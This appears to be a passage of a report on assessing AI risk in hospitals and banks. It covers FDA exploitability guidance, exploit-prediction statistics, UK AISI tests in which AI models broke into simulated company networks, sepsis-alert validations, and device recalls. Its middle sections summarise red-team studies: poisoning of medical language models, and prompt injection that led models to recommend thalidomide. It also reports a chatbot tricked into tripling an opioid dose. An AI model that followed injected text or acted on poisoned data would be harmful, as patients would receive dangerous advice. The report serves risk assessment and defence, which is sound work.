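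Testers of the scan reader should have the same access as the attacker in the threat model. If that attacker can add files to the image archive, the testers should be able to add files, see the resulting reports and try again. If they succeed, they have shown that such an attacker can cause the harm, but a failure shows only that these testers did not find a way in with the access and time they had.

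The hospital should record all of those conditions with the result, including how many attempts the testers made. The effort needed for the first successful attack is also worth recording, because a pass-or-fail report would list the system as "failed" whether the attack took an expert six weeks or a student an afternoon, and those two results call for quite different responses.

### Why the FDA rates exploitability

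US guidance for medical devices treats accidents and attacks differently for much the same reason. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, last revised in February 2026, recommends separate risk assessments for safety and security. Manufacturers assess safety risks under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. For security risks, the FDA considers it impossible to quantify the likelihood of an incident from historical data or modelling, so it wants manufacturers to assess exploitability instead.

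DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA revised the guidance to match its new quality-management rules, and issued the revision at a level meant for minor policy changes and technical clarifications.

The FDA says briefly that it avoids probability because cybersecurity failures can be intentional or unintentional, which makes them hard to predict. Its older guidance on devices already on the market explains the problem more fully. The probability of an exploit is hard to estimate because it depends on how complex the exploit is and whether exploits and toolkits are available, and these can change quickly. When someone publishes working attack code, far more people can attack a device even though the device itself hasn't changed.

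A manufacturer with no data could assume a reasonable worst case or set the probability to one. The FDA accepts both but suggests using a scoring system instead. If every probability is one, the manufacturer can rank flaws only by severity. An insulin pump flaw that anyone on the network can exploit would then get the same priority as an equally severe one that requires opening the pump's case.

The FDA gives the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as an example of a scoring system. Its factors include whether the attacker needs physical access or can work over a network, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether a user must act first, whether working exploit code exists and whether there is a fix. The manufacturer then considers how badly the flaw could hurt a patient. A flaw that affects a thermometer's reading may matter less than one that affects an insulin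 dose, even if both are equally easy to exploit.

Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life. The FDA warns that exploitability is likely to rise over that time. If a penetration tester, who attacks systems with permission, can exploit a flaw before launch, criminals will probably find it easier to exploit later. The FDA also recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay its data, which makes A in the second formula large from the start.

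Exploitability does not measure whether anyone wants to attack, so a flaw can be easy to exploit and still attract no attackers. A manufacturer also cannot directly compare an accident rate of 1 in 1,000 with an exploitability rating of "high". The FDA sensibly asks manufacturers to explain how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment, but doing so still requires judgement.

### The case for treating attacks statistically

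Many security specialists would say the FDA is too quick to give up on estimating the probability of attacks. Individual attackers are unpredictable, but so are individual drivers, and insurers can still estimate the risk of car accidents. Most criminals also reuse methods that have worked before, so records of past attacks can help estimate the likelihood of future ones.

The best-known attempt to use that record is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which covers flaws in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs). GitHub (2024) explains that a flaw with a score of 90.534% has a 90.534% chance of being exploited in the next 30 days. A flaw at the 95th percentile is more likely to be exploited than 95% of the others. According to daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge*, EPSS rescores every CVE daily, and more than 120 security vendors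 have adopted it.

Such forecasts can be checked, which is a strong point in their favour. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* describes three measures, called coverage, efficiency and effort. Suppose a company has 10,000 flaws and attackers will exploit 140 of them. The company uses the scores to choose 500 to fix, and 100 of those are among the 140. Its coverage is 100 out of 140, or 71%. Its efficiency is 100 out of 500, or 20%, and its effort is 5% of all the flaws. Picking 500 at random would catch seven on average. The developers report in Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* that the version released in June 2026 is a 23% improvement on the previous one.

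Insurance data also support the statistical case. An insurer needs to know roughly how many claims to expect, not which hospital criminals will attack next. With 10,000 clients, each with a 2% chance of a claim per year, it would expect about 200 claims a year, give or take 30 in most years. But this assumes that the claims are independent. If 1,000 of the clients use the same AI supplier, one attack on the supplier could produce 1,000 claims at once. Insurers can raise their prices at the next renewal, whereas a hospital may have to keep using a device for a decade. Past claims also provide little information about AI systems that companies have only just begun to use.

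#### What the 1.4% figure measures

The security company VulnCheck provides the most quoted figure on this side of the argument. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in those six months. The ratio was 2.7% in the second half of 2023, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025.

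The 1.4% ratio does not measure the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw, because some of the 495 flaws were published in earlier years and attackers may not exploit many of the new ones until later. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw is published.

The share of vulnerabilities counted as exploited depends on the definition used. The developers of EPSS found evidence of exploitation each month for around 12,000 of the roughly 239,000 vulnerabilities with a CVSS score, or about 5%. That count includes old flaws that criminals still use.

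The number of attacks can also grow while the share of flaws exploited stays low. In the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% compared with the previous six months, but published flaws rose by 45%, so the share fell. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by mid-November. The exploited share was still about 1.4%, which would mean around 1,400 exploited flaws. There were 48,150 CVEs in all of 2025, so even a 1.9% share would have meant only about 900.

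Other counts also show an increase. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that exploitations had almost doubled. Rapid7 (2026) found that, among new flaws with high CVSS scores, confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The number of usable attacks matters more to a hospital than their share of the growing catalogue of known flaws.

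Still, the data do not support the more alarming predictions about AI. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%, which is close to the share for all flaws. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, similar to the numbers in 2024 and 2025. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days.

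The larger problem for AI systems is that many of their weaknesses are not in the CVE catalogue. CVEs can describe flaws in the software around a model, and VulnCheck lists 28 exploited CVEs in AI products. But a phrase that tricks one bank's refund agent will probably never get a CVE number, so EPSS will never score it. The bank has no history to learn from until someone uses the phrase.

### How quickly the cost of an attack changes

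Statistical forecasts work best when the near future resembles the recent past. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced some of the clearest evidence on whether attacks meet this condition. It tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) estimated that each success cost about $2,900 to $3,500, while a human expert would need 14 hours and charge $1,750 to $2,625. Bowley concluded that the human was cheaper and more reliable.

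That comparison was already fragile. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human would need roughly 20 hours for the same network. At Bowley's hourly rates, that time would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model.

AISI then spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

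| Model | Completed runs in which it compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost fell by 61% between the two Astra models. The $168 figure is about a seventeenth to a twenty-first of Bowley's April estimate, and it was for a harder network. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and methods, but a forecast based on April's price would have been far too high by December.

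Twelve successes in 12 runs is a small sample. By the same calculation as before, the model's failure rate is below about 22% with 95% confidence, on this network and under these conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, the model's cyber safeguards were off and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff could be harder to attack, and the public version of the model may refuse to try.

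The safeguards may not protect companies for long. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Developers cannot withdraw these models or reliably stop people from removing their safeguards. If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, a comparable open model would arrive between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in performance.

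Zero Energy also illustrates the limits of a security test in which no attack succeeds. An assessor who had used only GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded no successful attacks, and could have become more confident in that result by repeating the test. A stronger model got in on every completed run. Repeating the same kind of test does improve an estimate of an accident rate, but here it would mostly have measured the limits of GPT-5.6 Sol.

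#### Why a stable rate can jump

An attack is worth the money to a criminal when q · G > C, where q is the chance of success, G is the gain and C is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a criminal could extort $2,000 from a small clinic. If an attempt costs $3,000, the clinic is not worth attacking, and its records may show ten years without an attack. If the cost falls to $168, the clinic is worth attacking even if only one attempt in ten succeeds, because the expected gain is $200. The risk has risen although the clinic's systems have not changed, and the clinic could not have predicted the rise from its ten years of records.

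This is the main weakness in using past attack rates for an AI system with a long life. It matters less for EPSS, which covers only the next 30 days and is updated daily. I would use EPSS to decide which known flaws to fix this week, but not to estimate the likelihood of an attack on an insulin pump in 2032. The FDA is asking about the pump's whole life, so its preference for exploitability seems right to me, as long as manufacturers revise the rating when attacks get cheaper.

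They may have to do this often. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimates of how fast models are improving, measured by the length of the cybersecurity tasks they can complete with 80% reliability. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The length would grow about threefold between annual security tests at the first rate, and almost sixfold at the second.

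The hospital should therefore set different expiry conditions for its two results. The accident rate for its scan reader holds until the model, the patients, the equipment or the way staff use the reader changes. An attack test result can go out of date even if nothing in the hospital changes, so the hospital should repeat the test when a much stronger attacking tool appears, without waiting for the next annual review.

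## Assessing a clinical AI tool

Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so researchers can compare an AI tool's warnings with how each patient fared. These comparisons have produced good evidence on accidental failures, some of it from tools in daily use at hundreds of hospitals. Evidence on attacks comes mainly from experiments, so a hospital that assesses a tool for both accidental failures and attacks has to work with two different kinds of data.

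### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Giving antibiotics and fluids early saves lives, so hospitals want to spot sepsis quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of them.

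The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported substantially better performance.

With the alert set to go off at a score of 6, the model flagged patients in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, the share of septic patients it flagged, was therefore 33%. For every 1,000 admissions:

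- 66 patients develop sepsis.
- The model flags 181 patients, of whom 22 have sepsis and 159 do not.
- The other 44 patients with sepsis get no alert.

A nurse who answers an alert would find sepsis about one time in eight. Even then, the alert might not help, because most of the 22 patients received antibiotics in time. Only about five did not, so roughly one alert in 38 was for a patient whose treatment was late.

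Epic disputed the result, largely over what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered its definition, based on billing codes alone, too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A hospital that reads a vendor's accuracy figure should therefore ask what the vendor counted as a case and when it considered the case to have begun. If the vendor sets that time late, an alert that arrives after the doctors have already acted can count as a success.

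Results elsewhere varied widely. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of only 14.7% over 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, with a median warning time of zero minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the original model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

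#### What the revised model changed

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can fine-tune, or adjust, using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new versions of a proprietary sepsis prediction model across 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site and every alert threshold.

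The table shows the results scaled to 1,000 visits. Some patients have no usable score because Epic advises against relying on the new model during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The first row uses a different definition of sepsis from the others, so comparisons with it are rough.

| Model and site | Patients with sepsis | No usable score | Flagged | Missed | False alarms |
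|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan | 66 | – | 22 | 44 | 159 |
| Revised, Michigan | 59 | 18 | 25 | 16 | about 160 |
| Revised, Oregon | 71 | 11 | 36 | 24 | about 105 |
| Revised, Emory (Atlanta) | 37 | 4 | 20 | 13 | about 60 |
| Revised, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 22 | 4 | 11 | 7 | about 40 |

The researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis patients with a usable score, so that figure is not a finding. If patients without a score count as misses, the alert caught only 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The number of false alarms is a finding, and it differs fourfold between Michigan and MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that is present on arrival than sepsis that develops during a complicated hospital stay.

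The alert threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or overwhelm its nurses with alarms, even with the same software. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls provide less detail than the sepsis studies, but they cover many products instead of one. Nearly all AI-enabled devices in the US reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is similar to one already on sale. The process does not require prospective testing on patients.

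Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, which covered about 935,000 units. Delayed or lost function caused another 44. Manufacturers began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

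Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and the year of clearance. This does not prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, because companies that skip it may be less careful in other ways too. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors press these companies to launch quickly. Alternatively, these companies may sell more units and so have more users to notice a fault.

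*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found recalls for 43 of 903 devices, a median of 1.2 years after approval. Only 13 of the 43 had reported a clinical performance study, and just one of those studies gave results by sex. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information on clinical studies was one of the strongest predictors of a recall.

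The 6.3% counts only devices with problems that someone noticed and the manufacturer acted on, so a hospital should not read it as a failure rate. The original sepsis model could miss two thirds of cases for years without being recalled. Recalls are even less informative about attacks. Lee and colleagues sorted them by the cause that the manufacturer gave, and none of their five categories was for tampering. If someone had altered a device so that it misread scans, the recall would probably have gone under "diagnostic or measurement errors".

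### A chatbot that judges how urgent a case is

Patients also use AI before they reach a hospital. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and said within weeks that about 40 million people were using it every day. Some of them ask whether they need to see a doctor and how soon, a decision doctors call triage.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health. Researchers wrote 60 patient scenarios across 21 specialties, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The team presented each scenario in 16 versions, for 960 interactions in all, varying details such as the patient's race, their insurance and whether a friend played down the symptoms. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that in this test ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 64.8% of cases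 suitable for home care as more urgent.

The 51.6% figure drew a lot of attention, but it rests on very few scenarios. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the released data and found that only four scenarios had the emergency department as the sole correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each had 16 versions, which gave 64 answers, and 33 of those were not urgent enough. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. ChatGPT Health therefore underrated the urgency of 88% of the asthma cases and 16% of the ketoacidosis cases, and neither number is a good estimate for heart attacks or strokes.

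Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave one version of each of the four cases to six other models and changed only the wording and the form of the answer:

- With the original exam-style question, which demanded one of four letters and banned follow-up questions, the models underrated 17% of cases.
- With a message in a patient's own style and a free-text answer, they underrated 50%.
- With the same message and a one-letter answer, they underrated 21%.

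In all the free-text "misses", the advice was to see a doctor within a day or two, usually the same day in the symptom-only cases. Many answers added conditional advice, such as going straight to the emergency department if a blood test was high, but the scoring had no category for this. A physician who reviewed 23 of the free-text answers judged 20 of them safe, and did not think the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once, as the benchmark required.

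This criticism of the headline figure is convincing, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the six-model test did not include it. The criticism also does not affect another of Mount Sinai's findings, which does not depend on how anyone converts prose into a letter. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis line to users at risk of suicide, but it did so less reliably when they described a specific plan to harm themselves than in some lower-risk cases.

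Chatbots can also be safe at one task and unreliable at another. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults one of three chatbots that help people prepare for an appointment. Independent clinicians rated all three similarly high for medical safety. But a patient preparing for a visit will soon see a doctor, so a mistake matters less than it would in triage.

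There is still little evidence from real patients about triage itself. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found only four eligible studies, all of tools that follow fixed rules rather than use machine learning. A hospital that wants to offer a triage chatbot would have to produce much of the evidence itself, preferably by testing the chatbot in conversations with simulated patients who can answer its questions.

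### Attacks in the laboratory

Alber and colleagues poisoned a language model that still passed its usual benchmarks. They assumed an attacker who can publish web pages but has no access to the developer or the hospital. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the attack needed only 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which replaced one million of the 100 billion tokens (word fragments) in the training data.

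A hospital has little control over the web data a developer used to train a model, but it can check the model's answers. Researchers at NYU Langone describe a filter that compares those answers with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content, so about 8% would still reach the reader. An attacker who adapted to the filter could probably get more through.

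AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes the experiment for readers who mostly deal with accidents. It is relevant to their work because a model can also pick up false claims from the web without any attacker. Filtering the model's answers helps whether the false claims were planted or picked up by accident.

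Prompt injection needs access at a later stage, when somebody is using the model. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* tested an attacker who could alter a patient's message on its way to the model. Three small commercial models each went through 12 medical scenarios, with and without the attack. They gave the unsafe advice in 4 of 108 conversations without the attack (3.7%) and 102 of 108 with it (94.4%). All six failed attacks were against the same model. In 69% of the attacked conversations, the unsafe advice persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

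A smaller test in October 2025 used the leading models of the time and the most dangerous scenario, in which a pregnant patient asks for help with nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, in all five of their attacked conversations, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of the three recommended it in the 15 conversations without an attack.

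These models are now more than a year old, and five attempts per model give only a rough success rate. The threat model also has a weakness, because someone who can alter a message in the patient's browser may also be able to alter the reply on the screen without manipulating the model. For a hospital, it would be more useful to test attacks hidden in documents that the model routinely reads, such as referral letters.

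A clinical AI tool can harm patients by leaking private information as well as by giving bad advice, and accuracy tests would not reveal the risk of leaks. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that a poorly secured model with access to patient records could disclose, for instance, who has HIV.

### An attack on a product in use

In January 2026 the security company Mindgard tested a chatbot made by Doctronic, a company Utah had just approved to renew prescriptions with AI. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the chatbot spread vaccine conspiracy theories, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment and tripled a patient's dose of the opioid OxyContin. Mindgard said in March that the flaws remained, although it had alerted Doctronic in January.

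This demonstration targeted a real product, which makes it stronger evidence than a laboratory test, but it did not involve a criminal obtaining drugs. It is unclear how far the result applies to the prescription service, because The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) reports that both Doctronic and the state described the vulnerable chatbot as the company's public-facing tool. An assessor would want to know whether the chatbot and the prescription service share a model, instructions or safeguards, and whether text from one can reach the other.

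Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the AI prescription programme. Doctronic's co-founder replied that physicians were checking every prescription in the first phase, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The state had previously said that the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases.

The 99% figure and Mindgard's results can both be right, because the 99% figure is evidence about the average loss (R) and Mindgard's results are evidence about the worst loss (W). Most patients want the prescription they already have, but someone who wants extra opioids would not send an ordinary request.

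### Are malicious attacks rare, or do they go unnoticed?

There are good reasons to expect few attacks on clinical AI. A criminal can make money from stolen records or by holding a hospital's computers to ransom, but usually earns nothing by changing the advice a stranger receives. These attacks also require some knowledge of how a particular hospital uses its AI tools, and many of these tools are new.

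Some people would gain from manipulating a clinical AI tool. Sellers of red ginseng, for example, would profit if the model recommended it to patients with cancer or diabetes, as it did in some scenarios of the prompt-injection experiment. Others might want to obtain opioids, or to spread false claims about vaccines regardless of who reads them.

Such attacks would be hard to detect. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives unsafe advice in 3.7% of ordinary conversations, as the small models did, and an attacker alters one conversation in every 1,000. Even if every altered conversation ended in unsafe advice, an audit of 1,000 conversations would find about 38 unsafe answers instead of 37. The staff would have no reason to suspect that one of them was different, and would probably report it as another mistake by the model.

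Both explanations are probably partly true. But a lack of reported attacks is reassuring only if the hospital could have recognised one. That would require keeping the exact text the model received, the documents it processed and the version in use. Without those records, the hospital cannot tell who or what caused the bad answers it counts.

### Assessing one sepsis alert for accidents and attacks

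For a hospital assessing a sepsis alert like Epic's, the main hazard is that a patient develops sepsis and nobody on the ward is warned in time.

#### A secure alert that misses most cases

Suppose first that the hospital uses the original model and has perfect security. No outsider can read the scores, nobody can change them without permission, and they arrive every 15 minutes, so confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact. An assessor would rate every known weakness as hard to exploit.

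If the hospital's patients resemble Michigan's, 66 patients develop sepsis in every 1,000 admissions, and 44 of them get no alert. More spending on security would not help them, because the model is working as designed. The hospital could have found the problem only by comparing the alerts with its own patients' outcomes.

#### An accurate alert with corrupted inputs

Suppose the hospital installs the revised model, validates it locally and is satisfied with the results. The validation measures how well the model performs on the data it receives. Those data come from blood samples, laboratory machines, bedside monitors and nurses' typed notes, and pass through several computer systems before reaching the model.

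A tool's score can depend on a single source of data, such as the blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available, so they had no usable score. Slow laboratory work can cause such delays by accident, but an intruder who delayed results from the laboratory's computer could leave more patients without a usable score, without tampering with the model.

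The threshold is another weak point. Someone could silence many alerts by raising it from 14 to 37, and the model's code and accuracy would look unchanged. A well-meaning employee might make the same change after reading that 37 works well at Emory.

Fine-tuning is a third way for errors to enter the model. The model trains on the hospital's old records and may learn any errors in them, whether they came from a coding mistake or an intruder.

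Monitoring would catch only some of these failures. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 visits a month, and the alert normally catches 25 of the 41 septic patients who have a score. If a faulty connection blocks a fifth of the alerts, the alert will catch about 20. Chance often moves the monthly number by about three, so one low month is weak evidence of a fault. After six months, the shortfall would be about 30 patients, too many to attribute to chance.

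An attacker who wants to harm one patient would reduce the count from 25 to 24, and averaging would not reveal the change. The hospital would do better to compare the values the model received with the laboratory's own copy, patient by patient. This would expose a single altered result as well as a faulty connection, unless the intruder could change both copies.

The hospital's statistics could also miss the worst cases. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. If the alert did not fire and the doctors never recognised the sepsis either, the patient would not be counted as septic. The same definition could also make the model look more accurate than it is, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that make the patient count as a case. Expert review of a sample of deaths, including those with no alert and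 no sepsis diagnosis, would help with both problems.

#### When staff trust the alert, and when they stop reading it

Staff can rely too much on an alert and assume that a patient is well because it has not gone off, and even a few such mistakes could cancel out the tool's benefit. In the 2021 validation, the original model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, and missed 1,709. Suppose the alerts would have led to prompt treatment for all 183. The tool would still do as much harm as good if the lack of an alert led doctors to delay treatment for one in nine of the patients it missed.

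Asking an AI how sure it is may not help catch its errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence, and 95.6% of the ratings were high, including those for all 23 cases in which the chatbots underrated an emergency. A clinic that sent only low-confidence answers to a doctor would have sent none of those 23. The African primary-care evaluation found that clinicians do not always catch such errors either.

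Too many false alarms cause the opposite problem, alert fatigue, which could also affect the generator's operators. At the four health systems, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 of the revised model's alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. If each check takes ten minutes, finding that patient takes about three and a half to six hours of work. If tired nurses act on only half of the alerts, a model that flags 60% of septic patients in effect flags 30%.

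Wong and colleagues suggest silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. In their simulation, this greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining ones were still false. An assessor should also test the gap this creates. If a nurse correctly dismisses a false alarm at noon, the system will send no more alerts about that patient until 8 p.m., even if the patient develops sepsis at 2 p.m. A loose sensor could trigger the first alarm, and so could someone who knew about the eight-hour rule.

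## Assessing AI in banking and markets

A bank that refuses a loan rarely learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, whereas a hospital can usually find out what happened to a patient after its AI tool gave no warning. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and the bank's model approves 600 and refuses 400, 300 of whom would have repaid. The bank can check the 600 approvals against repayments, but it has no records showing that 300 of the refusals were mistakes.

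An assessor has to decide early whose losses count. A bank tends to measure its own losses carefully, its customers' losses less carefully, and harm to everyone else hardly at all. A model can refuse a good borrower, block an honest customer's payment or let a criminal empty an account. A faulty trading system can bankrupt the firm that owns it. If many firms' systems react alike, they can push prices down across a market and hurt people who have never dealt with any of those firms.

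### Model risk management, step by step

Banks were checking their models long before modern AI. Model risk management is the practice of validating, documenting and monitoring the models on which decisions rest. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US regulators issued in April 2026, describes the current version. For a model that scores loan applications, the process would go roughly as follows:

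1. The developers write down what the model is for, such as scoring small loans to existing customers.
2. They test it on data it did not train on, including data from a different period.
3. The bank decides how much the model matters, based on how much money depends on it and what the bank uses it for. A model behind $5 billion of loans needs more scrutiny than one that predicts how many people will phone a branch.
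4. Validators examine the design, the assumptions and the data, and compare the model's predictions with what borrowers did.
5. Once the model is in use, staff keep checking its performance, and adjust or rebuild it if it gets worse.
6. Throughout, the bank keeps an inventory of its models and a record of who is responsible for each.

The validators need enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. Regulators call this "effective challenge". The same principles apply to a model the bank buys. If the supplier refuses to share its code or data, the validators have to rely more on comparing the model's predictions with outcomes.

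This process is good at catching wrong assumptions, poor data and models used outside their intended purpose. If a bank applied a model trained on salaried workers to self-employed borrowers, for example, a validator could find the error by comparing predicted and actual defaults in that group. Under the guidance, banks should also assess their models together, since several may depend on the same assumption and fail at once.

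However, the guidance never mentions attackers. Testing the model on last year's applications shows how well it detects the lies applicants told then, but not how well it would detect lies from people who have since worked out what it checks for. The guidance's examples of harm are also mostly harms to the bank, such as losses and errors in financial statements. Other laws protect applicants, but a validator who used only this guidance could approve the model that wrongly refused 300 people.

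### What replaced SR 11-7

For 15 years the main US guidance on model risk was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, developed it together and issued it in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the guidance described above, known as SR 26-2, but an assessor may still find SR 11-7 in a bank's policies.

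The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) also replaces a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC withdrew its version of the 2011 guidance and the examiners' handbook on the subject in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Unlike the EU's financial resilience law, the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

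SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore applies to a conventional machine-learning model that scores card payments for fraud, but not to the refund agent from the first section. The agencies tell banks to choose suitable controls for the tools it excludes. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still have to deal with the risks of these tools. Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, wrote in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some of what they needed to regulate AI.

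In November the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework for its bank examiners. The framework refers to AI as "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, but it also covers ordinary chatbots. It suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's "failure or misuse" increase, a phrase that includes both accidents and attacks. The system's technical sophistication matters less than these consequences. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

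Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework. Banks may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which is close to the distinction between the average loss (R) and the worst loss (W). They may also treat an agent's permissions as part of its attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker could get in or do damage. The framework is a better starting point for assessing an AI agent than SR 26-2, but it creates no requirements and guides only the OCC's own examiners. In April the agencies said they would ask for information on how banks use AI, so more guidance may follow.

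### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known software accident in finance, at Knight Capital, happened before modern AI and involved no attacker. Knight was a large US trading firm that used a program called a router to send orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013) traced the accident to 2005, when Knight moved a section of the router's code and broke a function that the firm no longer intended to use but never removed.

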